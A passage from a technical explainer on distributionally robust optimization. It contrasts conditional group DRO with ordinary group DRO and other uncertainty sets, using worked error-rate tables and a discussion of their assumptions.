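The method requires the source and target inputs to overlap and assumes that the true target lies in the set, which nobody can verify without target labels. Its finite-sample bounds apply to a simpler weighting method that ignores the loss, not to the full robust estimator. The experiment on images of clothing tests stability when the target inputs are corrupted, so it gives little evidence of how well the radii handle real changes in labels.

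Conditional group DRO instead learns from several labelled sources, such as hospitals, how labels given inputs can vary. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, fix the inputs to those of the target and let the label distribution be any mixture of the sources':

Q(y | x) = Σ_l γ_l · P_l(y | x), with weights γ_l that are nonnegative and sum to one

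The expected loss is linear in γ, so for a given model the worst case puts all the weight on one source. The worst-case loss is therefore the highest loss that any one source's labels would produce on the target's inputs.

Ordinary group DRO takes each source with its own inputs, which can hide a problem. Suppose a model has the following error rates, and that the target has equal numbers of x₁ and x₂:

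| Source | Share of x₁ | Error on x₁ | Error on x₂ | Average at the source | Average on target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 40% | 13% | 25% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The worst case is 22.5%, from source B, under group DRO and 25%, from source A, under conditional group DRO. Source A has a high error on x₂, but this had little effect on its average error in group DRO because A has few x₂ examples. If every source has the same input distribution as the target, the two methods give the same worst case.

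The mixture weights cannot depend on the input, so a target that resembles B on x₁ and A on x₂ lies outside the set. Its error rate is 30%. A target unlike any of the sources is also unprotected. If the sources had been mainland US states with mostly English-speaking populations, they might not have covered Puerto Rico.

In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues found that their method had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO and ERM at every proportion of the sources they tried. They measured that loss over their own uncertainty set, so the comparison shows that the method achieves its stated goal but not that the set matches real populations.

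The shared-input example shows how much the answer depends on the information behind each set:

| Set | What may happen to labels given inputs | What the developer must supply | Worst-case error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Nothing | α | 18% |
| Marginal with confounding | The expected loss may rise by up to δ at any input | α and δ | 18% + δ |
| Doubly-anchored | They may change within the radii | Target inputs and two radii | 37% at a radius of 0.1 |
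| Conditional group DRO | They may be any fixed mixture of the sources' labels | Target inputs and several labelled sources | 90% if each group is a separate source, 18% if the data are pooled |
| Joint | Any reweighting under the cap | α | 100% at α = 0.1 |

Conditional group DRO gives the exact answer if the two groups are already recorded as separate sources. Otherwise, a developer has to choose δ or a radius by judgement, or accept the joint bound.
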